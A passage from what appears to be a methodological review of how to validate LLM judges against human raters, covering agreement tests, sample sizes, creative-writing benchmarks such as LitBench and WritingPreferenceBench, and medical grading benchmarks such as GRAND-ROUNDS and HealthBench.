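The test assumes that the annotators' shared view is close to the truth, so a judge gets credit for repeating their misconceptions. Careless or unqualified annotators are also easier to beat, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the annotators agree and to use a small margin when agreement is low.

Ties can let a useless judge pass. In one set of news summaries, the experts' most common score for factual consistency was the top score on 89% of the summaries. A judge that gave every summary the top score would tie on at least that many and pass. Calderon and colleagues give more weight to items with rare labels to address this. Even then, the standard version treats all errors alike, so if safe and unsafe labels are equally common, approving an unsafe reply counts against the judge no more than blocking a safe one.

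The t-test needs at least 30 items per annotator, and the annotators have to label many of the same items, which busy specialists often can't do. Calderon, Reichart and Dror later helped to develop a version without this requirement, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026). It repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one label with the judge's, and checks how much disagreement rises. The default limit is a 10% rise. In simulations with known correct labels, AltRA-Test accepted more of the judges that were better than the human annotators than the t-test did, when both tests accepted worse judges at the same rate.

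The judge in the example would fail AltRA-Test. Two doctors disagree on 20% of replies on average. If the judge calls about as many replies unsafe as the doctors do, replacing one doctor's label with the judge's would raise that to about 26%, an increase of nearly a third. AltRA-Test looks like the better choice for a new study, but only if people agree with each other reasonably well. Omar and colleagues recommend a chance-corrected agreement of at least 0.2, because judges that answered at random began to pass when agreement fell below 0.1.

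Current models often fail. Omar and colleagues tested 18 LLMs as judges on 20 datasets, and the judges passed in 35% of the model-dataset pairings with a standard prompt and 47% with the best prompt for each. Results varied widely by task, from every judge passing on the sentiment of restaurant reviews to none passing on a dataset about persuasion. Researchers should therefore test a judge in their own field even if it has passed in another, as in a German law study that used the alt-test.

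### How many items to label

The usual 95% margin of error for an agreement rate p measured on n items is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At 80% agreement, 50 items give a margin of about 11 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 69% to 91%. With 100 items, the margin is about 8 points. A 5-point margin requires about 246 items, and a 3-point margin requires about 683.

How precise the estimate needs to be depends on the question. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), 100 items gave a margin of error of about 10 points, which was enough to tell a rate of 53% from one of 99% but would not separate 80% from 85%. The 50 to 100 items that Calderon and colleagues recommend are meant for a yes-or-no test with a wide margin, and they leave the judge's accuracy quite uncertain. AltRA-Test also benefits from a larger sample. In the simulations, judges that were better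 than the people passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200.

These figures hold only if the items are independent. Replies to the same prompt tend to share difficulties, so ten of them provide less information than ten replies to different prompts. The standard adjustment multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of replies per prompt and r is the correlation between results within a prompt. With ten replies per prompt and a correlation of only 0.1, the hospital would need 467 replies instead of 246. Collecting more prompts is usually better than collecting more replies per prompt.

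### Splitting the results

An average can hide a criterion on which the judge fails. When Calderon and colleagues tested LLMs on photographs of skin lesions, all the models passed the test for colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. When the models judged replies to queer teenagers, all of them passed the test for sensitivity but failed on four of the other nine criteria. Scoring several criteria doesn't require more replies, but it takes more of the annotators' time and adds more tests to correct for. With five domains and three annotators, Calderon and colleagues would correct all 15 p-values together and report how many domains the judge passed.

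Measuring the judge's accuracy separately on safe and unsafe replies requires more labels. If 8% of the chatbot's replies are unsafe, a random sample of 246 will contain about 20 unsafe ones. If the judge catches 80% of them, the margin of error on its recall is about 18 points. Even if it catches all 20, it could still miss up to 14% of unsafe replies overall. The hospital would have to label almost 3,100 random replies to find 246 unsafe ones. It could label fewer by searching for suspicious replies with keywords or a model, having doctors label those, and having them also label a random sample of the rest to see what the search missed.

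Validating the judge separately for each subgroup multiplies the required sample again. Four languages at 246 replies each require 984 replies, and separating safe replies from unsafe ones would require more. The human study in *ProactBench* had about four items for each combination of model and situation, which was too few to calculate a kappa for each model. Since no study can cover every split, the hospital should decide in advance which ones could change its decision. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) also shows that a study gets more from its budget by collecting more human ratings where the judge's scores predict them poorly. A pilot study can identify where that happens.

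### Three common mistakes

Recruiting annotators from at least two institutions allows the team to compare agreement within each one and between them. Using a single institution is convenient and, as Buckley and colleagues note, common in medical studies, but colleagues may share local habits that doctors elsewhere would reject. Their close agreement then makes the baseline look better than it is. A judge can learn these habits too. Buckley and colleagues raised a small model's agreement with physicians by 4 to 15 points by training it on the physicians' scores, but they warn that the model also takes on the panel's biases. If the institutions' annotators differ, a single pooled test can hide the difference. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that followed the larger group usually passed such a test. They suggest testing each group separately, which takes at least three annotators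 per item in each group.

Using another model's verdicts as reference labels saves even more money, but it makes the test circular, since two models may agree because they make the same mistakes. On one set of diagnostic cases in the study by Buckley and colleagues, physicians gave an average score of 74%, GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude Opus 4.6 gave 57%. Someone who used GPT-5's scores as the reference would have concluded that Claude was about as strict as it should be, even though its average was 17 points below the physicians'.

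Model-made labels can also make a judge look worse than it is. In *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026), a Qwen judge matched human labels 81% of the time but GPT-5.4's labels only 73%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured 86% agreement when the same judge repeated its verdicts and 76% between different judges, so the choice of reference model could easily change the result. Models can still help find candidate items, as long as people label them. The labelers shouldn't see the model's verdict first, because it may sway them, as GPT-4's verdicts swayed some MT-Bench voters.

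The third mistake is to test the judge on items that are easier than the real work. Suppose a judge is right about 98% of easy replies and 65% of hard ones. On a test with 70% easy replies it scores 88%, but if only 30% of the hospital's replies are easy, it will be right about 75% of the time. Researchers can accidentally make a test too easy by throwing out disputed items or taking all their bad examples from a weak model. The hospital should keep disputed replies in the test and report results on them separately, and it should include mistakes made by the chatbot it uses. When the hospital switches to a better chatbot, the remaining mistakes will probably be harder to spot, and the old validation result may no longer apply.

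## Testing judges of creative writing

Creative writing has no ground-truth labels, because no fact can show that one short story is better than another. Careful, qualified readers may disagree about which is better, and a single reader may find them equally good. Researchers can only test a judge of fiction against readers' preferences, so the result depends on whose preferences they choose and how they record them.

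### How far readers agree

Some of the disagreement among readers follows a pattern. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) fitted a separate model to each reader's choices, using measurable features of the texts, then grouped the readers by which features mattered most to them. General readers mostly fell into one group and literary critics and other experts into another, while literature students were spread over both. The general readers and the experts came from different datasets, so differences between the stories may explain part of this split.

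There is also a good case that trained assessors agree on much of what makes writing good. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1982 study by the psychologist Teresa Amabile in which expert writers agreed closely when they ranked poetry and prose. It adds that creative writing master's courses at different institutions assign much the same books, although this may only show that the teachers had similar training. Experts also agree more when their verdicts on several qualities are added up. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) notes that, on one set of creativity tests, agreement was moderate on single tests and strong on the total.

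Readers agree more about creative writing when the texts differ widely in quality. Almost everyone prefers a finished story to an incoherent one, but any panel can disagree about which of two competent stories is better. Expert labels are therefore close to ground truth for a judge that only has to reject bad drafts, but much further from it for one that has to choose between good drafts.

### When a reader would accept either answer

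Most studies make readers pick a winner even when they have no preference. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects tests of LLM judges. Suppose 40% of readers prefer story A, 20% prefer story B and 40% would accept either. If the last group splits evenly, the vote is 60 to 40, the same as if 60% preferred A and 40% preferred B. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the readers' real views from such votes unless the instructions tell readers what to do when several verdicts seem reasonable.

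This can make a good judge look bad, since people and LLMs may break ties differently. For example, a judge might have exactly the same spread of views as the readers but give every tie to the longer story. It would then vote 80 to 20 for A if A is longer and 60 to 40 for B if B is longer.

In experiments with 11 rating tasks and eight LLMs, the usual method of choosing a judge by its agreement with people's forced choices often picked the wrong one. On a task about toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with those choices, and Mistral Small came seventh. But when the researchers allowed for comments that a person could reasonably label either way, Claude's decisions about what to block were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral's. This result depends on an assumption about how often a person who chose one label would have accepted the other, because the datasets held only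 forced choices. None of the tasks involved creative writing, where ties are probably more common.

The simplest remedy is to add a "tie" option and tell raters exactly when to use it. If that isn't possible, Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting raters mark every verdict they find reasonable, then comparing the share of raters who accept each verdict with the share of the judge's repeated answers that accept it. For an existing dataset, collecting both single-verdict and multiple-verdict ratings on about 100 items worked almost as well. The main creative writing benchmarks don't test ties, because their builders removed pairs with close scores.

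### The limit set by divided readers

Disagreement among readers limits the score a judge can reach, even when every reader has a clear preference. If 70% of readers prefer text A to text B, a judge does best by always choosing A, which matches a randomly chosen reader 70% of the time. The majority vote of three readers varies less than a single reader's choice. If p is the share of readers who prefer A, the majority chooses A with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784 when p is 0.7.

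| Readers who prefer A | Two readers agree | Best judge matches one reader | Best judge matches majority of three | Best judge matches majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |

When readers split 70–30, two of them chosen at random agree only 58% of the time. A judge that always picks the majority's choice would agree with a random reader 70% of the time, 12 points above this human baseline, and could pass the alt-test without being a better reader.

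The table assumes that readers vote independently and split the same way on every pair, but real splits vary. If readers divide 90–10 on half the pairs and 50–50 on the rest, the average is still 70%, but the limit against a majority of three falls from 78.4% to 73.6%. If researchers keep only pairs on which all three readers agree, the limit in the 70–30 case rises to 92.7%, but they lose 63% of the pairs. An accuracy of 70% could therefore be close to the limit or well below it, depending on how the readers split and which pairs the researchers kept.

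### Upvotes as labels

LitBench takes its labels from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to prompts and upvote the ones they like. Fein and colleagues paired stories and treated the one with more upvotes as better. They left out stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs whose totals differed by less than 25%. They also kept a pair only if the story with more upvotes was posted later, because older stories have had more time to collect votes. The longer story still won in 65% of pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner.

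This left 2,480 test pairs, with stories averaging 550 words. The cleaning made a clear difference. A small reward model trained on pairs without the timing rule scored only 65% on the test. Another, trained with the timing rule but without length balancing, scored 70% and usually preferred the longer story.

Strong judges did fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the votes on 73% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 71% and GPT-4.1 on 70%, compared with 58% for the small Llama 3.1 8B. The best reward model, which the team trained on 43,827 older pairs from the same forum, reached 78%.

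Upvotes combine the views of many readers, but they measure popularity on one website. Fein and colleagues warn that people also vote for social reasons and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. Voters don't compare the two stories directly, and a label can rest on a margin of only four votes, 14 against 10. When the team read 50 pairs, they found that the winners often had a twist or a good joke. In three of the six prompts they tried, they asked the judges which story would get more upvotes, so a high score may partly reflect knowledge of what Reddit likes and would be of little use to a literary magazine.

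### Expert tests of creativity

An older approach was to ask experts specific questions about a story. In 2024, Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues adapted the Torrance Test of Creative Thinking, a 1966 test of human creativity, into 14 yes-or-no tests for fiction, including originality of theme, originality of form, and flexibility of perspective and voice. Three experts applied them to each of 48 stories and explained their verdicts. These expert labels show where a story succeeds or fails, but 48 stories are too few to compare judges precisely, and a list of criteria may leave out part of what readers respond to.

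Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much such lists leave out. They gathered 317 million real-world judgments on 2.8 million texts, including upvotes, book deals, awards and magazine editors' picks. They then compared how well these outcomes could be predicted from criteria that LLMs had written and scored, and by a model trained directly on the texts and outcomes. In code, maths, journalism and law, the written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference. In creative writing, humour and peer review, they captured between 61% and 85%. The gap was largest for community votes and smallest for choices by editors and prize juries, so a rubric should work better for a judge that imitates an editor than for one that predicts upvotes.

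### WritingPreferenceBench

Trained raters are a compromise between a crowd of voters and a few literary experts. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) used them to build WritingPreferenceBench, which has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of responses. Two writing instructors drafted the tasks, and 20 LLMs wrote five responses to each. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the task. The remaining responses were meant to match in correctness and length and differ only in creativity, style and emotional effect.

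Eleven raters took eight hours of training and scored responses from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant good enough to publish. A pair of responses entered the benchmark only if at least two of three raters preferred the same one and the scores were at least one point apart. The pairs cover eight genres, but not all are creative in the usual sense. "Functional documents", for example, includes meeting minutes and product manuals.

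Ying and colleagues tested seven reward models and 14 zero-shot judges, which are general LLMs given instructions but no training for the task. The four reward models that output only a score averaged 52.7% over the two languages, and the judges averaged 53.9%. The other three reward models write out their reasoning before deciding, and the best of them, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, reached 81.8% in English. The means below are calculated from the individual results.

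| Type of model | Number tested | English, mean (range) | Chinese, mean (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models that output only a score | 4 | 52.3% (46.8–62.6%) | 53.1% (51.2–55.6%) |
| Reward models that reason first | 3 | 67.0% (56.8–81.8%) | 62.1% (50.3–73.3%) |
| Zero-shot judges | 14 | 55.5% (46.4–68.7%) | 52.0% (42.0–62.7%) |

The results also varied greatly by genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80% on English poetry and 35% on English scripts. AceMath-7B, a reward model built for maths, scored 62% on Chinese role-playing and 18% on Chinese poetry.

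### Do the claims hold up?

Ying and colleagues conclude that judging creative quality may require explicit reasoning, because the best reasoning reward model scored 81.8%, 29 points above the average for score-only reward models. But this compares one group's best result with the other's average. The three reasoning models average about 65% over both languages, which is 12 points above the score-only average. One of them scored 62.5% in English, no better than the best score-only model, at 62.6%. Reasoning didn't reliably help the zero-shot judges either. OpenAI's o3 scored 48% in English, while Doubao 1.5 Pro, which doesn't reason first, scored 69%.

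They also describe the averages of 52.7% and 53.9% as no different from chance, but many individual models' scores do differ from chance. A judge guessing on 1,200 pairs would usually score between 47% and 53%, because the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,200), or about 1.4 points. Nine of the 14 judges scored above that range in English and one scored below it. In Chinese, where 600 pairs give a range of 46% to 54%, five scored above and four below. Some judges modestly share the raters' taste and others lean the opposite way, so averaging their scores makes the group look as if it were guessing.

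Judges that lean the opposite way from the raters may favor features the raters had learned to mark down. The scoring guide gives only 1 point to texts that follow a rigid template, such as a subheading on every paragraph, or use technical words where they don't belong. On Chinese promotional writing, all 14 judges scored below 50%. The steps between the scores suggest that this genre has more than 100 pairs, so chance is unlikely to explain the result.

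Many of the other swings between genres could be luck. Scores on Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, which implies only 11 pairs. AceMath's 18% is two right answers out of 11, and another reward model's 82% is nine. English scripts have about 23 pairs, so the margin of error is 20 points either way. Even so, 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50% on them, which suggests a shared bias against what the raters valued in a script, at least in these few examples.

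The results table probably also contains a mistake. The English rows for AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, two unrelated reward models, agree in nine of ten figures, and the tenth differs by one point. Someone seems to have copied one row over the other. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reprints the Skywork row in its own comparison. The mistake hardly affects the group's average, but it weakens the claim that a 27-billion-parameter reward model was no better than an 8-billion-parameter one, at least in English.

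The rules exclude pairs on which the raters had no common preference, and the one-point gap probably removes many two-to-one splits as well. The remaining pairs should be easier to judge than a random sample, which makes low scores more concerning. The benchmark also can't show how a judge handles stories that divide readers. Ying and colleagues don't report how often another trained rater would match the final labels, so the 81.8% figure has no human baseline.

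The lengths aren't well matched, either. In English, the preferred responses average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians are closer, at 962 and 792. This difference would raise the score of a model that favours long texts, and it may have helped the best reward model. The two strongest judges, Doubao 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the 20 LLMs that wrote the responses. If raters liked these two models' writing, a bias towards their own work would have raised their scores as judges.

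### Newer judges on the same pairs

LongJudgeBench, the benchmark of long outputs, tests more recent judges on creative writing. Chen, Dong and colleagues took its 263 creative writing pairs from WritingPreferenceBench, so this isn't independent evidence. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Without a rubric, the eight judge set-ups scored between 51% (GPT-4o mini) and 64% (Qwen3-32B with reasoning on). GPT-5.2 scored 53%, and Kimi K2.6 scored 56%. The margin of error is about 6 points, so the judges' ranking is uncertain, but none came near 81.8%.

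Giving the judges a rubric helped only GPT-5.2, which gained almost 5 points. Every other judge stayed the same or lost up to about a point. This fits Spangher and colleagues' finding that written criteria miss part of what readers like.

Position bias explains some of the low scores. When the order of the two texts was reversed, Kimi K2.6 changed its choice in 11% of pairs, DeepSeek V4 Flash in 62% and GPT-4o mini in 79%. A judge that changes its choice is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it gets half a point for that pair. If DeepSeek never declared a tie, its overall score of 58% means it was right on about 72% of the pairs where it kept its choice. The same calculation gives 57% for Kimi, which was consistent but often disagreed with the raters. Running both orders and counting a changed choice as "no preference" would make DeepSeek more useful, though it would then give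 a verdict on only 38% of pairs.

### Why LitBench gives better results

Strong judges reached 70% to 73% on LitBench, well above most scores on WritingPreferenceBench. The most likely reason is that the LitBench stories were written by people whose skill varied widely, while the WritingPreferenceBench texts were all written by LLMs and the filter had already removed the worst of them.

A second experiment by Fein and colleagues supports this. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their trained reward model to pick the best and worst. When 46 crowdworkers compared the two, they preferred the story the reward model had ranked best 57% of the time and the other story 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge of the Reddit stories, did no better than chance. Even the reward model did much worse than its 78% on the Reddit stories, although the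 top and bottom of 64 stories should have been easy to tell apart.

The labels and genres differ too. LitBench's upvotes pool more readers than WritingPreferenceBench's panels of three, which can raise the maximum score a judge can reach. LitBench contains only stories, while WritingPreferenceBench also has scripts, advertisements and memes. The age of the judges doesn't explain the gap, since Claude 4 Opus, a later model than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 61% on WritingPreferenceBench in English. The lower figures are more relevant to a developer comparing the output of modern LLMs.

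Whether a judge scores stories individually or compares them also matters. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected ratings from people and an LLM judge for 100 Reddit stories and 100 LLM stories. People gave the two sets similar average scores for creativity, 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5. The judge gave the human stories 4.90 on average and every LLM story a 5, so its scores could not rank the LLM stories. Among the human stories, the rank correlation between the judge's scores and people's was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. A correlation of 0.23 means ordering roughly six pairs in ten correctly, fewer than strong judges did on LitBench by comparing stories directly. The study used only one judge, but its result is a good reason to prefer pairwise judging for fiction and to be wary of any LLM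 judge that compares human writers with LLMs.

Results on the two benchmarks also seem to conflict on whether reasoning helps a judge. On LitBench, training a reward model to write out its reasons lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found the opposite with preferences from Reddit votes. The training method may explain the difference. LitBench's reward model learned to imitate explanations by GPT-4.1, while in the later study, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right verdict, produced a larger gain than imitation. But the advantage reversed when the researchers used the judges to train a model to write, so the judge that does best on a fixed set of stories may not be the best one for training a writing model.

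### Fitting a judge to one reader

A publisher or novelist may not care what most readers think. If a judge only has to imitate one editor, its score is limited by that editor's inconsistency, not by disagreement between readers. In *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment*, Kumar, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fitted small models to the individual experts in the Torrance-style data, using five of the 14 tests.

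The method uses two models. The first learns how far an expert's written explanation shifts its own verdict on a story, and learns to recognise which expert wrote the explanation. The second receives the size of that shift, the story and the question, and predicts the expert's yes-or-no answer. Agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa) was 0.36 to 0.43, depending on model size, compared with 0.11 to 0.17 for ordinary training on the same data. The fitted models' verdicts had correlations of 0.52 to 0.61 with the experts' verdicts, compared with 0.24 for GPT-5, which was given a single example of the expert's verdicts.

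These results may be inflated. The formula for the shift includes the expert's explanation of the verdict the model has to predict, although the description of the test stage mentions only the story and the question. If the model did receive the explanation, it had a strong hint that it would not have for a new story. The data also contain only 48 stories. When Kumar and colleagues trained on four of the tests and checked the fifth, kappa rose to between 0.40 and 0.51. That is surprisingly high for a test the model had not trained on, and the model may have benefited from training on the same expert's other verdicts on the same stories.

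A team that wants to fit a judge to its editor should therefore test the judge on new stories, without showing it anything the editor wrote about them. The team should also have the editor judge some pairs twice, a few weeks apart. If the editor gives the same verdict 82% of the time, no judge can be expected to agree with the editor more than about 90% of the time, by the arithmetic in the table of divided readers.

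## Testing judges of medical answers

Medicine has more settled facts than creative writing does, so a judge's verdict on a medical answer is more often clearly right or wrong. But accuracy counts every wrong verdict equally, even though some do far more harm than others. A doctor loses a few minutes if the judge rejects a sound answer, while a patient may die if it approves one that tells someone with crushing chest pain to rest until Monday.

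Omissions can do as much harm as false statements, and DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* that patients can't see what was omitted. For example, a reply may describe a drug's benefits correctly but leave out a dangerous interaction. A judge can catch the omission only by checking the reply against the information it should have included.

Physicians also disagree with one another. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 physician verdicts on whether a chatbot's reply met a given criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of the items, and on 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. Differences between physicians, such as how strict or lenient they were, accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, while most of the variation was specific to the item. Missing information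 or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of a split, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Benchmark builders could therefore reduce disagreement by writing fuller questions, though most of it would remain.

### GRAND-ROUNDS

Buckley and colleagues built GRAND-ROUNDS, a benchmark for judges of clinical reasoning, mostly using data from seven published studies. It contains 9,217 scores that 11 physicians gave to 5,250 responses written by 160 clinicians and nine LLMs. The benchmark tests judges on responses to five of its tasks. Two tasks ask for a list of possible diagnoses, one for difficult published cases and one for real emergency patients. The other three are reasoning towards a diagnosis (scored on a 19-point rubric), deciding on treatment, and writing a consultation note.

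The judges received the published rubric and no examples. On the two diagnosis lists, scored from 0 to 5, a judge counted as agreeing with the physicians if its score was within one point of theirs. On the other tasks, the two scores could differ by at most 10% of the maximum score. The last two columns show results for Qwen3-32B, an open model, and PrecepTron, a judge that the team trained from it.

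| Task | Physicians with one another | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | PrecepTron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, published cases | 92% | 74% | 83% | 87% | 82% | 92% |
| Diagnosis, emergency patients | 88% | 91% | 86% | 87% | 87% | 91% |
| Diagnostic reasoning, 19 points | 67% | 28% | 68% | 30% | 46% | 61% |
| Treatment decisions | 95% | 84% | 80% | 71% | 72% | 80% |
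| Consultation notes | 77% | 82% | 78% | 75% | 76% | 81% |

No off-the-shelf judge matched the physicians on all five tasks. Claude and Gemini each matched them on two, and GPT-5 on none, although it came within two points on two tasks. Even these results overstate how well the judges did relative to the physicians, because the team compared the judges with a reconciled or average physician score where one existed, but compared the physicians with one another.

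Strict grading probably explains much of why the 28% and 30% results on the 19-point rubric are so low. On average, Claude and GPT-5 scored these responses about three points lower than the physicians, and the test allowed a difference of just under two points. A judge could rank the responses in exactly the same order as the physicians and still fail this test. Claude and GPT-5 did better on weighted kappa, which credits near misses, at 0.48 and 0.54, but were still far below Gemini (0.80) and the physicians (0.92).

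Strictness changes from task to task, so adding three points to every score would not reliably correct for it. Claude's average was 17 percentage points below the physicians' on the published cases and 4 points above it on the emergency patients. A team would have to measure the offset on its own task. The sample is also narrow, because the 185 responses in the diagnostic reasoning test concern only four patient cases. The judges might rank differently on other cases.

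### Training a judge on a few cases

PrecepTron has 32 billion parameters and can run on a single 80 GB graphics processor, so a hospital can use it without sending patient data elsewhere. Buckley and colleagues trained it with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a separate small set of additional parameters for each rubric.

Training used 2 to 46 patient cases per task. One case can supply many examples, and the two diagnostic reasoning cases supplied 93 scored responses. High scores were much more common than low ones, so the team repeated examples from the rarer score ranges up to five times. Without this repetition, agreement on consultation notes was almost the same (77% instead of 79%, averaged over three training runs), but weighted kappa was 0.51 instead of 0.72 because the judge gave the most common scores too often.

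PrecepTron matched or exceeded the physicians' agreement on both diagnosis lists and on consultation notes. It trailed them by 6 points on diagnostic reasoning and by 15 on treatment decisions, where Claude, without any training, did better. The emergency result is also mixed, since training raised agreement from 87% to 91% but lowered weighted kappa from 0.68 to 0.60. The abstract's description of "physician-level consistent scoring across tasks" is too generous, because the gap is large for treatment, the kind of judgment closest to patient care. The treatment test also covers only three cases.

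Prompting worked less well than training. Adding five scored examples to Qwen's prompt lowered its agreement on consultation notes from 76% to 67%, and using an automatic prompt optimiser lowered its agreement on treatment decisions from 72% to 63%.

PrecepTron also reproduced the main findings of five published studies without new human grading. This shows that it learned how those physicians score, but not that their scores were correct. In one of the team's own examples, GPT-5 read only the first 20 tokens of a case about a 70-year-old woman with a racing heart and suggested three common causes of a fast heartbeat. The correct diagnosis was a fistula, an abnormal passage, between the oesophagus and the sac around the heart. PrecepTron gave the list a 5, the score for a list that contains the correct diagnosis. Buckley and colleagues call this a borderline judgment that may reflect lenient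 physician grading, but by the wording of the scale it is a false pass.

GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the rubric points on all four diagnostic reasoning cases after reading 50 tokens or fewer, according to PrecepTron. Buckley and colleagues suspect that the rubrics reward good guesses. If so, a judge could agree perfectly with the physicians and its scores could still reveal little about whether a chatbot can reason through a case.

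### The judge that always approves

Many medical benchmarks use rubrics of yes-or-no criteria. The best known is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to a comparison in *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, and a single LLM, GPT-4.1, grades the answers.

Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, shows how misleading overall agreement can be with such criteria. MAM-AI is an assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that runs offline on an Android device. Before using an LLM to grade its answers, Ren tested five candidate judges on 6,853 criterion checks that physicians had already labelled. Where the physicians agreed with one another, they had marked 85.2% of the criteria as met, so a judge that always answers "met" would score 85.2% on those criteria while missing every failure.

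The table splits each judge's agreement by the physicians' verdict. The last column is the average of the two split figures, calculated from Ren's results.

| Judge | Overall agreement | Agreement on met criteria | Agreement on not-met criteria | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% | 70.5% |
| Nemotron 253B | 87.4% | 92.9% | 55.3% | 74.1% |
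| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.1% | 80.7% | 69.5% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% | 76.0% |

Three of the five judges score lower overall than the judge that always approves, and GPT-5, the best at finding failures, comes last. Out of 1,000 criteria, physicians would mark 148 as not met. GPT-5 would catch 121 of these but wrongly reject about 255 criteria that the physicians accepted. Llama 4 Maverick would catch only 66 and wrongly reject about 32.

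The best judge depends on the task. Ren chose gpt-oss-120b, partly because it is open and partly because it marked criteria as met almost as often as physicians did. This choice is sensible for measuring a chatbot's average score, where errors in opposite directions can cancel out. GPT-5 would be safer for screening individual replies for danger, if someone has time to check its false alarms. Balanced accuracy can't separate the two, and Cohen's kappa, calculated from the same figures, would put Nemotron first (0.49) and GPT-5 last (0.32). Whichever summary measure a medical study uses, it should also report the judge's accuracy on met and unmet criteria separately.

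### How OpenAI checked HealthBench's grader

OpenAI used macro F1, a measure that gives the two verdicts equal weight. For each verdict, "met" and "not met", it combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

For each verdict, TP (true positives) counts the times the judge gave it correctly, FP (false positives) the times the judge gave it wrongly, and FN (false negatives) the times the judge should have given it but didn't. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts. In HealthBench's test data, 77% of physicians' verdicts were "met". A judge that always says "met" would have an F1 of 0.87 for that verdict and 0 for the other, so its macro F1 would be about 0.44.

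GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a system for building clinical LLMs, reports 0.698 for another judge, Gemma 4 31B, and 0.672 for physicians when each is compared with the others who labelled the same reply. Both judges did at least as well as a typical physician on this measure, though the physicians' score is low.

The check involved 186 physicians and 29,511 items, but all the items concern just 34 general criteria, such as whether a reply refers an emergency patient to urgent care. Most of HealthBench's criteria apply to a single conversation and may name a particular drug or test. These may be easier to judge because they are more concrete, but the check didn't test them. Its results therefore apply better to HealthBench Consensus, a subset that uses only the general criteria, than to HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations.

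The result also applies only to GPT-4.1. When *MeditronFO* graded OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with Gemma, the model's HealthBench Consensus score was 6.4 points below OpenAI's published score. The difference varied with the type of criterion, so no single correction would make the two graders' scores comparable. Users can easily change graders by accident, because Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public tool for running the benchmark, uses GPT-4o mini unless they pick another model. The tool can also run the comparison with physicians, which is worth doing before relying on a different grader.

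Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) introduced HealthBench Professional, a later version for clinicians' tasks. In about a third of its examples, physicians tried to make a model fail. The best system, GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, scored higher than physicians who had unlimited time and web access. The original check can't show that a grader scores these harder tasks fairly, or that it is equally fair to answers by people and by LLMs. Testing either would require physician labels on the new answers.

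Other benchmarks have adopted OpenAI's measure with much smaller checks. For *LiveMedBench* (2026), two physicians and the grader assessed 50 cases. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians assessed 159 answers, all from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without seeing one another's verdicts or the judge's. This second benchmark explicitly requires that the judge's macro F1 reach the lower quartile of the physicians' scores or that its 95% confidence interval include their average. Stating the rule is good practice, but the second condition is too easy to meet, because a smaller study has a wider interval and so is more likely to pass a weak judge.

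### Same verdict, different reasons

DeLucia and colleagues tested whether judges can tell complete medical replies from incomplete ones. The judges were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5 Mini and OpenBioLLM-70B, a model with extra biomedical training. Their instructions ranged from a three-point scale to a checklist for each question.

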